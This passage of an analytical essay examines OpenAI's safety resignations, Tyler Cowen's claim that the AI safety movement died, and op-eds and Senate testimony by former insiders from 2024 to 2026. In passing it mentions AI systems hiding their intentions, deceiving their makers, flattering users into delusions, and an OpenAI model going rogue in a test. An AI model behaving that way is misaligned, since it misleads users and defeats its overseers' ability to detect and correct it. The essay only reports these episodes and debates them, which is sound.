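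For someone who wanted to make advanced AI safe, Salib wrote, OpenAI was arguably the best place to work. It had the leading models to study, talented colleagues and a great deal of money. An employee would also be well placed to warn others if a truly dangerous system appeared. Salib thought Leike, Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, another departed member of the governance team, would give all this up only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety research.

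Salib also considered whether OpenAI had solved the problem of controlling AI, or had discovered that it would never build anything powerful enough to be dangerous. Either would have made the team obsolete, and its leaders might have been complaining to stay relevant. Salib found this implausible because neither Leike nor Sutskever needed to work on safety. Leike had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made chatbots useful, and Sutskever had helped create GPT-2, OpenAI's first successful language model. Both could have had equally prestigious jobs making AI more capable.

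Or perhaps people at OpenAI had come to disagree, reasonably, about how dangerous AGI would be. Even then, Salib thought, disbanding the team within a year of creating it would be "wildly irresponsible" while the chief scientist and other safety experts remained worried.

He thought that either OpenAI had given up safety for profit, or the people who left were deluded and the company had been "just kidding all along". He doubted that OpenAI had invented the danger as advertising, since cigarette companies and opioid manufacturers try to hide the harm their products do.

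The resignations also changed Salib's view of the November firing. Once safety researchers had started leaving and complaining about the same leaders, he found it harder to see the firing as ordinary corporate politics, with directors resenting a powerful founder.

### Where Salib's argument is weak

Sutskever's departure fits this argument poorly. Salib noted that only Leike had left "explicitly in protest", but he still counted Sutskever's departure as a sign that the company had turned against safety, and he did not mention that Sutskever had expressed confidence in OpenAI. A simpler explanation is that Sutskever had tried to remove his boss, failed, and stayed away from the office for six months. Most people in that position would eventually leave, whatever they thought about AI.

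Salib also exaggerated what the researchers were giving up. If Leike could not get computing power, OpenAI was no longer the best place for his research, however good its models were. By the end of May he had joined Anthropic to continue the same work, and in June Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Leike's move supports Salib's argument in part, because he seems to have left over how OpenAI treated safety research. But changing employers is a much weaker signal than abandoning the most important work of one's life.

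The comparison with cigarettes doesn't hold up either. Causing cancer doesn't make cigarettes more appealing, but an AI that could threaten humanity would have to be extremely capable, and OpenAI sells capability. In 2023, some critics had accused Altman of using warnings about AI's dangers as marketing. Salib could have given the better answer that marketing can't explain why former employees were criticizing OpenAI.

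His reading of November depends partly on a mistake. He wrote that the board had said it did not trust Altman to share "safety-relevant information". In its announcement, the board accused Altman of a lack of candour but did not say what about. The resignations make it more likely that Altman's critics inside the company had serious grievances, but they don't establish that the directors shared Leike's, which were mostly about the months after the firing.

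OpenAI's leaders may have sincerely feared AI in 2015, and still feared it somewhat in 2024, while customers and investors took up more and more of their attention. This explanation falls between betrayal and pretence. Salib came close to it at the end, when he suggested that OpenAI was "simply beginning to act like a normal company". An Atlantic article from those weeks had the headline "OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now". That comparison makes sense even to a reader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, because it assumes only that a company with a high-minded mission started to care more about growth.

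Altman later gave this reading some support. He told the New Yorker, in remarks that Tech Brew quoted, that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

### What the resignations are evidence of

"Alarm bells" could mean either that OpenAI was neglecting safety or that AI really is catastrophically dangerous. The resignations are good evidence for the first claim and very weak evidence for the second.

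Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief with new evidence, makes the difference easier to see. It uses three numbers: how likely the claim seemed beforehand, how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Likelihood before the resignations | Chance of protest resignations if the claim is true | Chance of protest resignations if it is false | Likelihood afterwards |
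|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI neglects safety | 30% | 40% | 10% | about 63% |
| AI is catastrophically dangerous | 10% | 35% | 30% | about 11% |

Under the first row's assumptions, leaders would neglect safety at 300 of 1,000 companies like OpenAI. Researchers would resign in protest at 40 percent of those 300, or 120 companies, and at 10 percent of the other 700, or 70 companies. Leaders would therefore be neglecting safety at 120 of the 190 companies with protest resignations, or about 63 percent.

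In the second row, AI is catastrophically dangerous in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds, and researchers resign in 35 of those 100. They also resign in 270 of the 900 worlds where AI is not catastrophically dangerous. So AI is catastrophically dangerous in 35 of the 305 worlds with resignations, or about 11 percent. The resignations therefore give someone who started at 10 percent hardly any reason to change their mind.

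(The two rows imply different overall chances of a resignation, but this does not affect the answers, because only the ratio between the two middle columns matters. Replacing 35 and 30 percent with 21 and 18 percent would still give about 11 percent.)

In the first row, the resignations are four times as likely if the claim is true, because neglect makes safety researchers resign. In the second row, they are almost as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Leike and his colleagues worked on controlling advanced AI because they were worried about it long before they left, and they would have been just as angry about the missing computing power if their fears were completely mistaken.

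The small gap between 35 and 30 percent allows for the chance that they had seen something frightening inside OpenAI. Leike didn't claim that he had. His estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which Mowshowitz discussed that week, was between 10 and 90 percent. That range is worrying, but its width suggests he had not just found out whether a catastrophe was coming. If he had written that one of OpenAI's models had tried to escape from its researchers, the gap between 35 and 30 percent should be much larger.

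The 10 percent in the first row may be too low, because people on the losing side of a power struggle often resign, even from well-run companies. Doubling it to 20 percent lowers the result from 63 to 46 percent. The resignations would still count against OpenAI, but a reader could reasonably wait for more evidence, such as Kahn's report about the computing power.

Salib can still be right to feel alarmed. Suppose a disaster requires both dangerous AI and a careless company, and that neither makes the other more likely. On these invented numbers, the chance of both rises from 3 percent to about 7 percent. Nearly all of that increase comes from the company looking more careless, rather than from AI looking more dangerous.

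### Cowen's obituary for a movement

Tyler Cowen, a George Mason University professor and Bloomberg Opinion columnist, wrote that people would remember May 2024 as "the month that the AI safety movement died" (quoted from the version in Financial Advisor). Bloomberg titled the column "The AI 'Safety Movement' Is Dead", and The Irish Times ran it on 23 May as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024).

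In *The death of the AI safety movement?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen explained that he had drafted the column before some of the controversies at OpenAI and that his argument did not depend on how anyone interpreted them. The column's timing makes it easy to mistake for a comment on Leike and Sutskever.

Cowen thought the movement had probably peaked in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, an idea he had opposed. He argued that it had since lost the support of politicians and AI companies. A group of senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had just published a plan for AI policy that emphasized federal research money and staying ahead of China, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released more capable products that spring.

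He also questioned whether the danger was real. Stock markets were reaching new highs, which he would not expect "if the end of the world were nigh". Leading scientists were not publishing models in Science or Nature that predicted catastrophe. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, had since published a model in which AI raised world output only modestly. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, had written a more optimistic book, and his institute at Oxford had closed.

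Cowen did not think any of this was a reason to panic. People had never made a major technology completely safe in advance. Nobody worked out the dangers of the printing press before using it, and although it produced some dangerous books, it was still a great benefit. He wanted companies to build AI systems, let people use them and fix problems as they arose. Altman and Brockman told Leike something similar. Like Stuttaford's comparison with aviation, this argument works only if people survive the early mistakes and notice them.

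### What the Senate actually proposed

Cowen was right about the emphasis of the senators' plan. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, noted that critics disliked the plan's focus on innovation and its lack of detail. Mowshowitz read the plan almost line by line in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* (thezvi) and found that "existential" and "catastrophic" each appeared only once, in an appendix.

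But the senators had not dismissed the danger. They listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that had led them to form the group. They wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI, and asked committees to work out when the law should require companies to have a model evaluated before releasing it. Mowshowitz was disappointed that they left the hard decisions to others, but he thought they were asking good questions and heading in the right direction.

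Cowen's column contains some evidence against its claim that the safety movement had died. He wrote that the biggest obstacles to AI development were hundreds of bills in state legislatures, including one in California that would "require pre-approval for advanced systems". Mowshowitz read that bill, SB 1047, as requiring developers to evaluate their own models, a much milder requirement. The California Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 at about the time the column came out, which suggests that the movement still had considerable support in the state where most of these companies are based.

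The academic evidence is mixed too. While Cowen's column was circulating, Science published *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 others. The paper came from leading scientists and appeared in one of the two journals Cowen had named, though it wasn't the kind of formal model he had asked for.

Acemoglu's paper offers little comfort because its reassurance depends on the assumption that AI will not be very powerful, and Cowen himself thought Acemoglu was underestimating it. Bostrom's new book, *Deep Utopia*, is largely about how people might live if AI turned out well, not how likely that is.

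On his blog, Cowen made the claim more cautiously. He wrote that safety work would continue in many forms but that "AI safetyism" had "peaked" as an intellectual movement. A movement past its peak can still have a lot of influence, and Cowen was still arguing with this one in August 2026.

### What had died

Mowshowitz put off a full answer to Cowen because so much else was happening in AI that fortnight, but he remarked that "rarely has timing of attempted inception of such a claim been worse". He meant that Cowen was trying to plant the idea just as events were making it look silly, since OpenAI was in the middle of a scandal over its treatment of the people who had warned about safety.

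A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post gave a more useful reply. The reader thought the hope that companies would make AI safe by restraining themselves had died, and that people would now rely on governments to restrain the companies.

This describes the two episodes at OpenAI much better than Cowen's headline does. The board lost its fight within five days, and the superalignment team lasted ten months. Anyone who had trusted the board or the team had good reason to want laws instead. The events weakened the safety movement inside OpenAI, but they may have made its case more convincing to people outside the company.

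Cowen's evidence about product releases also fits this reading. He took the release of better AI by four companies as a sign that the worriers had lost. Salib saw in the same race companies building systems "as capable and as autonomous as possible" before anyone knew how to control them. Both were right that the companies were not slowing down, but that does not establish whether they should have.

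### Whether calm markets are reassuring

Cowen's argument from stock prices has outlasted the rest of the column, and he has continued to develop it. He argues that if investors had good reason to expect a catastrophe, some of them would start selling. The argument has some force, because investors lose money if they ignore bad news and so have a strong incentive to notice it early.

The obvious objection is that nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 90 percent chance that AI will double the value of her shares and a 10 percent chance that it will kill everyone (these numbers are also invented). She should buy the shares, because if AI kills everyone, it will make no difference to her how she invested. High share prices are therefore compatible with a risk of extinction that most people would find intolerable.

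Cowen answered this in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024). He argued that an investor could profit before the end, because prices should fall as warning signs appear, and still have time to spend the money. When he made this point at a conference in Berkeley, several people told him there would be no warning, because a superhuman AI would hide its intentions. Cowen replied that they were predicting that neither events nor their own arguments would ever persuade even the few investors whose trades move prices.

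That is a fair criticism of anyone who claims both that the evidence is piling up and that nobody will see it coming. It works less well against someone who thinks the evidence is ambiguous and that markets can be slow to react. The American stock market reached a record high in February 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading between countries and weeks away from shutting down much of the world.

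By August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen was telling people who feared AI to buy puts, which are contracts that pay out if prices fall. If they thought markets were bad at pricing this kind of risk, he wrote, that was "all the more reason to spend on those puts". He suspected they held back because, deep down, they did not believe their own predictions.

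Matthew Yglesias gave the best reply a month later, in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026). He reported that people worried about AI had mostly advised him to buy investments, and that he had followed one tip, to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, with good results. Those people believe that AI will transform the world and that this has a real chance of ending in human extinction. The second belief affects which policies they want, but their investments depend on the first. Optimists about AI share the first belief, so they buy the same things. Yglesias wrote that, in financial terms, the opposite view is that "it's all a bubble".

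If he is right, share prices can show how powerful investors expect AI to be, but not whether it will be safe. Yglesias admitted it was "a little embarrassing" for the worriers that their view was so hard to tell apart from optimism.

Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be a better test. People who expect to die soon or become very rich have less reason to save, so either expectation should raise rates. If rates stay low, investors probably expect neither, which would be equally strong evidence against an imminent catastrophe and an imminent age of plenty.

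Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired from the superalignment team, later founded Situational Awareness, an investment fund that specialized in AI. Cowen reported that the fund lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026, during one of the periodic scares that AI was a bubble.

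## Former insiders on the opinion pages, 2024 to 2026

Two of the directors who had fired Altman published an op-ed in The Economist on 26 May 2024, three days after The Irish Times ran Cowen's column declaring the AI safety movement dead. Columnists had by then spent six months interpreting the firing with little help from the people who carried it out. After the op-ed, former directors and employees increasingly wrote opinion pieces themselves.

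### Toner and McCauley's case for regulation

Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, recalled joining the board "cautiously optimistic" and hoping that OpenAI's way of governing itself could be a model for other AI companies. They now believed that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

They wrote that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI, because a charity controlled it and its board's job was to uphold the mission. They concluded, "Unfortunately it didn't work." Companies without such a board would presumably do worse, so governments had to start writing rules.

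Klein had reached much the same conclusion on the day Altman returned, but he was an outsider, while Toner and McCauley could describe what they had seen. They said "long-standing patterns of behavior" by Altman had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety protocols. According to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern* (2024), they cited senior leaders who had told them of a "toxic culture of lying". They also thought Altman's return to the board and the loss of safety staff "bode ill" for the experiment.

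Their conclusion holds as long as what makes money sometimes differs from what is good for the public, even if AI can't kill anyone. They also admitted that bad rules could burden small companies, and they warned lawmakers not to let the leading AI companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Business Insider pointed out that Altman was one of the 22 members of an AI safety board that the Department of Homeland Security had just set up.

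OpenAI may not have been the most favourable case, though. It depended on a single company for most of its computing power, and its board had several empty seats. Toner and McCauley also helped run the experiment, so they had a reason to blame its design instead of their own handling of the firing. But even if the directors were at fault, the public should not rely on a safeguard that works only when a few part-time directors outmanoeuvre a popular chief executive.

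Toner's defeat seems to have made her more influential. TIME (2024) reported that more senior officials had sought her views that year than ever before.

### What the new directors answered

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied in The Economist four days later. They rejected their predecessors' account and wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" (quoted in Reuters, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, 2024).

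In that sentence, Taylor and Summers described how Altman treated the new board over six months, which does not answer Toner and McCauley's criticism of how he treated the old one. Altman had just lost his job over a lack of candour, and a law firm was investigating him, so he had good reason to be candid with his new directors. Taylor and Summers also called him "consistently collegial" with his managers, but they did not say whether senior leaders had complained to the old board that he lied.

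Taylor and Summers did answer one question directly, citing the WilmerHale review to say that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the firing. Marcus called this a straw man, because the old board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, and noted that the word "candor" appears nowhere in their reply. He was mostly right, but Toner and McCauley had brought up safety protocols themselves, so Taylor and Summers did not invent the connection.

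Toner had also said in an interview that week that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Taylor and Summers replied that OpenAI had released it as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. Their reply may explain why nobody thought to tell the board, but it does not contradict Toner's account.

Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reports how Taylor and Summers responded to the main argument, that companies cannot govern themselves. They pointed to a new safety committee and to voluntary commitments that OpenAI had made to the White House, both of which are examples of self-governance. They added that OpenAI supported "effective regulation" and that Altman had "implored" lawmakers to regulate AI, so both sides publicly supported regulation. But Altman had also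 called himself "super nervous about regulatory overreach", and neither side's article made clear how much regulation he would accept.

### The right to warn

The next warning came on 4 June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them were from OpenAI. The four who still worked there withheld their names, as did two of the seven who had left. The other five, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, signed openly. So did Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and was the only current employee to give his name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

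The signatories listed risks ranging from greater inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction. They asked for permission to talk about their concerns, but did not ask the companies to stop or slow down. They argued that AI companies know much more than the public about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, and have little obligation to share it. Until governments can oversee the companies, they said, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the things these employees worried about were legal.

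They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that people had already earned.
2. They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. They would let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

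The fourth goes furthest, though the signatories softened it by promising to use an anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed. A company could still object that its employees would decide what was adequate.

The four anonymous signatories had some reason to fear for their jobs. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of being fired by OpenAI. Aschenbrenner claimed the company had complained, among other things, that he told outsiders, including a think tank, that AGI would probably become a government project. Mowshowitz thought that if this was true, OpenAI had searched for reasons to fire him and found none.

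### Roose returns to the losing team

Kevin Roose reported on the letter in the New York Times the day it came out. The previous November he had announced that Team Leviathan had lost. Roose (2024) gave most of the article to several of its members, who accused OpenAI of recklessness. He wrote that the company had other troubles, including copyright lawsuits and a quarrel with Scarlett Johansson over a chatbot's voice, but that "nothing has stuck" like the charge that it was careless about safety.

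His November column had delivered a verdict, with winners, losers and a grand theory of what they were fighting about. In June he mostly reported what the insiders alleged and what OpenAI replied. He kept some distance from the insiders, noting that several had ties to effective altruism and that critics accused the movement of promoting doomsday scenarios. He still called the firing "an attempted coup". He didn't withdraw his verdict that the capitalists had won, and he had no need to, because the insiders were complaining about that same outcome.

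Kokotajlo, Roose's main source, made predictions and also recounted his dealings with Altman. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50 percent. In 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and he said Altman had claimed to agree but changed little.

Kokotajlo's most specific allegation was that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of its search engine, Bing, in India without approval from the "deployment safety board" it shared with OpenAI. The board was supposed to review new models before the public could use them. He said some OpenAI employees believed this version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

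Microsoft's spokesman denied it. The first version of Roose's article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, includes only the denial. After publication, Microsoft looked again and confirmed that Bing had run a small test with an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. Madhyamam, an Indian news site that summarized a later New Yorker investigation, reported that McCauley heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it.

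Casey Newton had written about the letter before Microsoft changed its story. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he wrote that readers hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. He said Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was about the Bing test, and noted that Microsoft denied it. Newton expected the letter to be "a Rorschach test". People who already feared AI would be reassured that some employees took the danger seriously, and everyone else would see doomers making dire predictions without evidence.

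He was right that the letter contained little evidence, which he blamed partly on the confidentiality agreements. But the one allegation he cited as thin turned out to be true.

### Why conduct persuaded people whom predictions did not

Kokotajlo's claim about Bing was testimony about something a company had or had not done, so Microsoft could check it. His 70 percent estimate of the chance of catastrophe was a prediction, which Microsoft can't confirm, though an insider may have better grounds than most people for making one. The skipped review shows that two companies had a safeguard and that one of them ignored it at least once, but it doesn't make the 70 percent estimate any more accurate.

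Much of what people learned about OpenAI in May and June 2024 was testimony about how the company had behaved. The exit contracts were written documents, and former staff knew whether the superalignment team had received its computing power. A writer could accept all of this and still think superintelligence was a fantasy.

Newton found the argument about AI safety "a bit tedious" and thought the harm chatbots had done so far was more funny than terrifying. Yet he agreed with the letter's central demand and ended by saying that employees ought to be able to talk about what they saw. He recognized the story from Meta and Google: a company hires idealists to make its products safer, loses interest, cuts their budget, and breaks up the team when they complain. The group's unpaid lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, had also advised Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook's internal research in 2021, and journalists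 who had covered her could understand Kokotajlo without a theory of superintelligence.

The money at stake also made the testimony more believable. Kokotajlo told Roose that the shares he had put at risk were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. This makes him look sincere, but it doesn't prove him right about AI, since people also sacrifice a great deal for mistaken beliefs.

Writers with other concerns also used this evidence. A Fortune (2024) commentary cited Toner's allegations, the missing computing power and the Johansson affair as reasons to consider Altman "fundamentally untrustworthy". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* told readers to study Roose's article and then press Congress for regulation.

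Members of Congress followed what the insiders said, though not always carefully. In a letter to Altman about the exit contracts, two Democrats, Warren and Trahan, wrote that a group of current and former employees had said in their open letter that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words come from an email that Kokotajlo sent to his team when he resigned, and the open letter contains nothing like them. Warren and Trahan had attributed one man's judgment of OpenAI to all thirteen signatories, two of whom had never worked there.

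### The Senate hears from insiders

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on what it called insiders' perspectives on AI. Toner and Saunders testified, along with Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta.

Saunders gave the senators both sorts of testimony. He predicted that AGI could plausibly arrive within three years, and he said that for long periods while he was at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. The second claim would probably be more useful to a sceptical senator. It is a specific allegation that the company could be made to answer, and a senator who doesn't fear rogue AI may well worry about China stealing an American model.

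Toner talked more openly about catastrophe than she and McCauley had needed to in The Economist. She told the senators that the leading companies were entirely serious about building AGI, and that if they succeeded, AGI would be extremely disruptive at the least and at worst might lead to human extinction.

### Adler and Hitzig: nearer harms

In January 2025 Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced he had left. In a post on X that Fortune (2025) reported, he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and said no company knew how to align it.

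In April 2025 a group of former employees tried a legal argument instead. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to remove the nonprofit's control over the company. According to Fortune, they argued that the plan would violate a duty OpenAI owed to the charity's beneficiaries, meaning humanity in general. An official could accept this argument without having an opinion on how dangerous AGI would be.

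By October, Adler was writing about erotica in the New York Times. In the op-ed, which DT Next's *Moral hazard* reprinted, he recalled that in 2021 his team had found a customer's role-playing game using OpenAI's models to write sexual fantasies, including some that involved children. OpenAI then banned erotic uses. Adler said he was worried that users were becoming intensely attached to chatbots, not about erotica itself. He thought this attachment could be dangerous for people with mental health problems.

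Altman had just announced that OpenAI had "mitigated" these problems and would allow erotica for adults, and Adler wanted proof that they had been mitigated. Earlier that year the company had released a version of ChatGPT that encouraged users' delusions, then withdrawn it and admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Adler wrote that such a test costs less than $10 in computing power. OpenAI had also published figures on how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts, but it gave no earlier figures for comparison, so nobody could tell whether the numbers were falling. Adler suggested regular public reports, perhaps every quarter.

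He still worried about larger dangers. He argued that a company wanting to build technology that could shape civilization "must show it can manage today's simpler risks first". An AI that deceives its makers may be much harder to detect than harm to mental health, which people can see and measure.

This is a good argument for distrusting a company that fails the easier test, but passing that test wouldn't show that the company could pass the harder one. OpenAI could make ChatGPT entirely safe for vulnerable users and still have no idea how to control an AI smarter than its own staff.

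Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay in February 2026 because the company was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, creating what she called an unprecedented "archive of human candor". OpenAI promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig compared the company to Facebook and replied that it was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2026).

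The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* points out that Hitzig didn't trust OpenAI to keep its promises, though she did not object to advertising in itself. Like Toner and McCauley in their essay, she thought that a company's good intentions would give way to its need for money. Readers will eventually be able to check whether she was right, because she was predicting how OpenAI would behave.

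At the end of the essay, Hitzig named the two outcomes she feared most. She listed a technology that manipulates people who use it for free and one that benefits only those who can pay for it, but not human extinction. She cited MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide which researchers may use their health data, as an example of how users could control their data.

Mrinank Sharma, who led work on safeguards at Anthropic, had also left the industry that same week, with a much vaguer message. He wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions and, as HeraldNet reported, said he would study poetry in England. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* preferred Hitzig's warning because it was about "something real and imminent". That preference is understandable in a journalist, although a danger that is hard to describe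 can still be the larger one.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

The newest of these op-eds returned to the risk of catastrophe, arguing from OpenAI's conduct. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in an essay for The Atlantic in early October 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) summarized his argument that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that the inevitable errors become more serious as its systems become more capable. His example was the company's failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during a test.

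Robinson was kinder about his former colleagues than Kokotajlo had been. He thought they were clever people trying to make good choices in a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and layers of backup, so that no single human mistake could cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

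Nuclear engineers could teach an AI company a lot about checklists, backups and reporting mistakes. But they also understand how a reactor works and what makes it fail, and nobody understands large AI models nearly as well. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers. Constantin also reported that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model that had failed the company's own safety tests, which suggests that caution does sometimes delay its products.

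By then, Robinson hardly needed to persuade OpenAI's leaders that AI was dangerous. In September the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published an essay on the subject, in which he warned against recklessness and called the idea of racing ahead at all costs "absurd" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Constantin wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down and that Altman had backed him. When leaders agree that the danger is real, a departing employee can add most by describing whether they act as if they believe it.

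Some still focused on the danger. OpenAI researcher Vie McCoy resigned in a statement on X on 4 December 2026, as *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports. McCoy feared that humanity might survive, and even prosper, under permanent machine rule, and summed this up as "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)".

### Reasons to discount a former insider

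Former insiders often have a grievance. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in a dispute with Sam Altman, the man they were accusing, and people who resign in protest have usually lost some argument at work first.

They may also have a new employer that benefits from their criticism, as Leike did at Anthropic. This objection applies to only some of them. Hitzig went to a fellowship at Harvard. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, was leaving the AI industry because he feared that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Nanda was working for another of OpenAI's competitors when he signed the right-to-warn letter, but the letter's demands also applied to his own employer.

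A more serious problem is that many of these people, like Leike, took up safety work because they already feared AI. Kokotajlo came to OpenAI from an AI safety organization. He had once expected AGI around 2050, and working at OpenAI did lead him to expect it sooner. But he changed his forecast because AI was improving so quickly, and by 2024 anyone with a ChatGPT account could see much of that improvement.

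Newspapers also don't publish op-eds by people who left an AI company and thought it was fine. Newton wrote in 2024 that most of OpenAI's employees seemed content and that plenty of people wanted to work there. In the week Hitzig resigned, two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI also left and posted friendly farewells on X. Bloomberg described Robinson as joining "a growing chorus" of worried employees. The chorus probably was growing, but AI companies also employed far more people in 2026 than in 2023, so the number of warnings would have risen even if the proportion of worried employees had stayed the same.

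This matters most when readers have to take the writer's word. Kokotajlo's motives became irrelevant to the Bing story once Microsoft confirmed it, but they still bear on how much weight to give his 70 percent estimate. Toner and McCauley's charge that Altman had misled the board was about conduct, but the public could check very little of it in May 2024. Readers of The Economist had to decide whether to believe two people who had lost their seats on OpenAI's board or two who were members at the time.

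## Whether the firing was about safety: the evidence from 2023 to 2026

Three of the four directors who fired Altman have since explained their decision under oath. Mira Murati, who supplied much of the evidence against him, has also testified. Most columnists assumed in November 2023 that the board wanted OpenAI to be more cautious, and the testimony makes it possible to check that assumption.

The directors may have removed Altman because they thought he was pushing OpenAI to build and sell AI too fast (the pace explanation). Or they may have removed him because they no longer believed what he told them, which could happen on any company's board (the honesty explanation).

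The oversight explanation has elements of both. In this account, the directors stopped believing Altman and found this intolerable at OpenAI in particular, because they depended on him to tell them whether the company was following its own safety procedures. They could have fired him for this reason without thinking that any product was dangerous or any schedule too fast, as long as they thought they might not find out about such problems.

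### The denials of November and December 2023

Brad Lightcap denied that the board had acted over safety in a memo to staff the day after the firing, and Emmett Shear denied it in a post on X when he took over. Their denials count against the pace explanation, but only a little. Lightcap was trying to calm staff, and few chief operating officers would have told them then that the product might be unsafe. Shear was better placed to know, since he had dealt with the directors who hired him. But he denied only a "specific" disagreement about safety, and a board without one can still doubt that its chief executive would tell it about a problem.

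The most dramatic safety explanation for the firing appeared on 22 November, when news reports linked it to Q*, a secret OpenAI project on logical and mathematical reasoning, and to warnings about the project that had reportedly reached the board shortly before the vote. The system could reportedly do about as much mathematics as a grade-school pupil. Later testimony weakened the case that a sudden discovery prompted the firing. Toner testified that the firing had no single cause, and Sutskever testified that he had been considering it for at least a year.

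Ezra Klein changed his view of the motive for the firing within ten days of publishing his column. *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business* (2023), a blog post of 2 December, includes a partial transcript of a podcast on which Klein interviewed Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. Klein told them that safety was "clearly" not behind the dispute between Altman and the board. Both sides had told him this, but he had refused to believe it because a disagreement about safety seemed so fundamental to the company. He said he "finally was convinced of it".

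Both sides denied that the firing was about safety, but their agreement is weaker evidence because each had a reason to deny it. Altman's allies did not want customers to think OpenAI was reckless, and the directors were being ridiculed as doomers. Klein's conclusion still carries some weight, because he had talked to people who knew more than he did and gave up an explanation that would have suited his column.

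He kept the column's main argument. He said the directors had tried to use their power, though not "on very strong grounds", and it turned out they couldn't. He also worried that the new directors would be stronger managers but would not share Toner and McCauley's views on AI safety. Roose agreed, and expected OpenAI to run much more like a traditional technology company. Newton called the outcome "truly tragic" because he wanted people who took the dangers seriously to sit on company boards, and this was a major setback for them.

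None of them retracted the claim that safety had lost in November. In effect, they treated that loss as a consequence of the firing, instead of treating concerns about safety as its cause. This is consistent, since directors who care about safety can fire someone for another reason and still lose their seats.

Later in December, The Washington Post reported that complaints about Altman's allegedly abusive behaviour had been a major factor in the board's decision. Such behaviour may affect safety indirectly, though it has no obvious connection with how fast a company develops AI. Part-time directors learn about a company mostly from its senior employees, and employees who fear the chief executive are less likely to report a problem.

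### What WilmerHale ruled out

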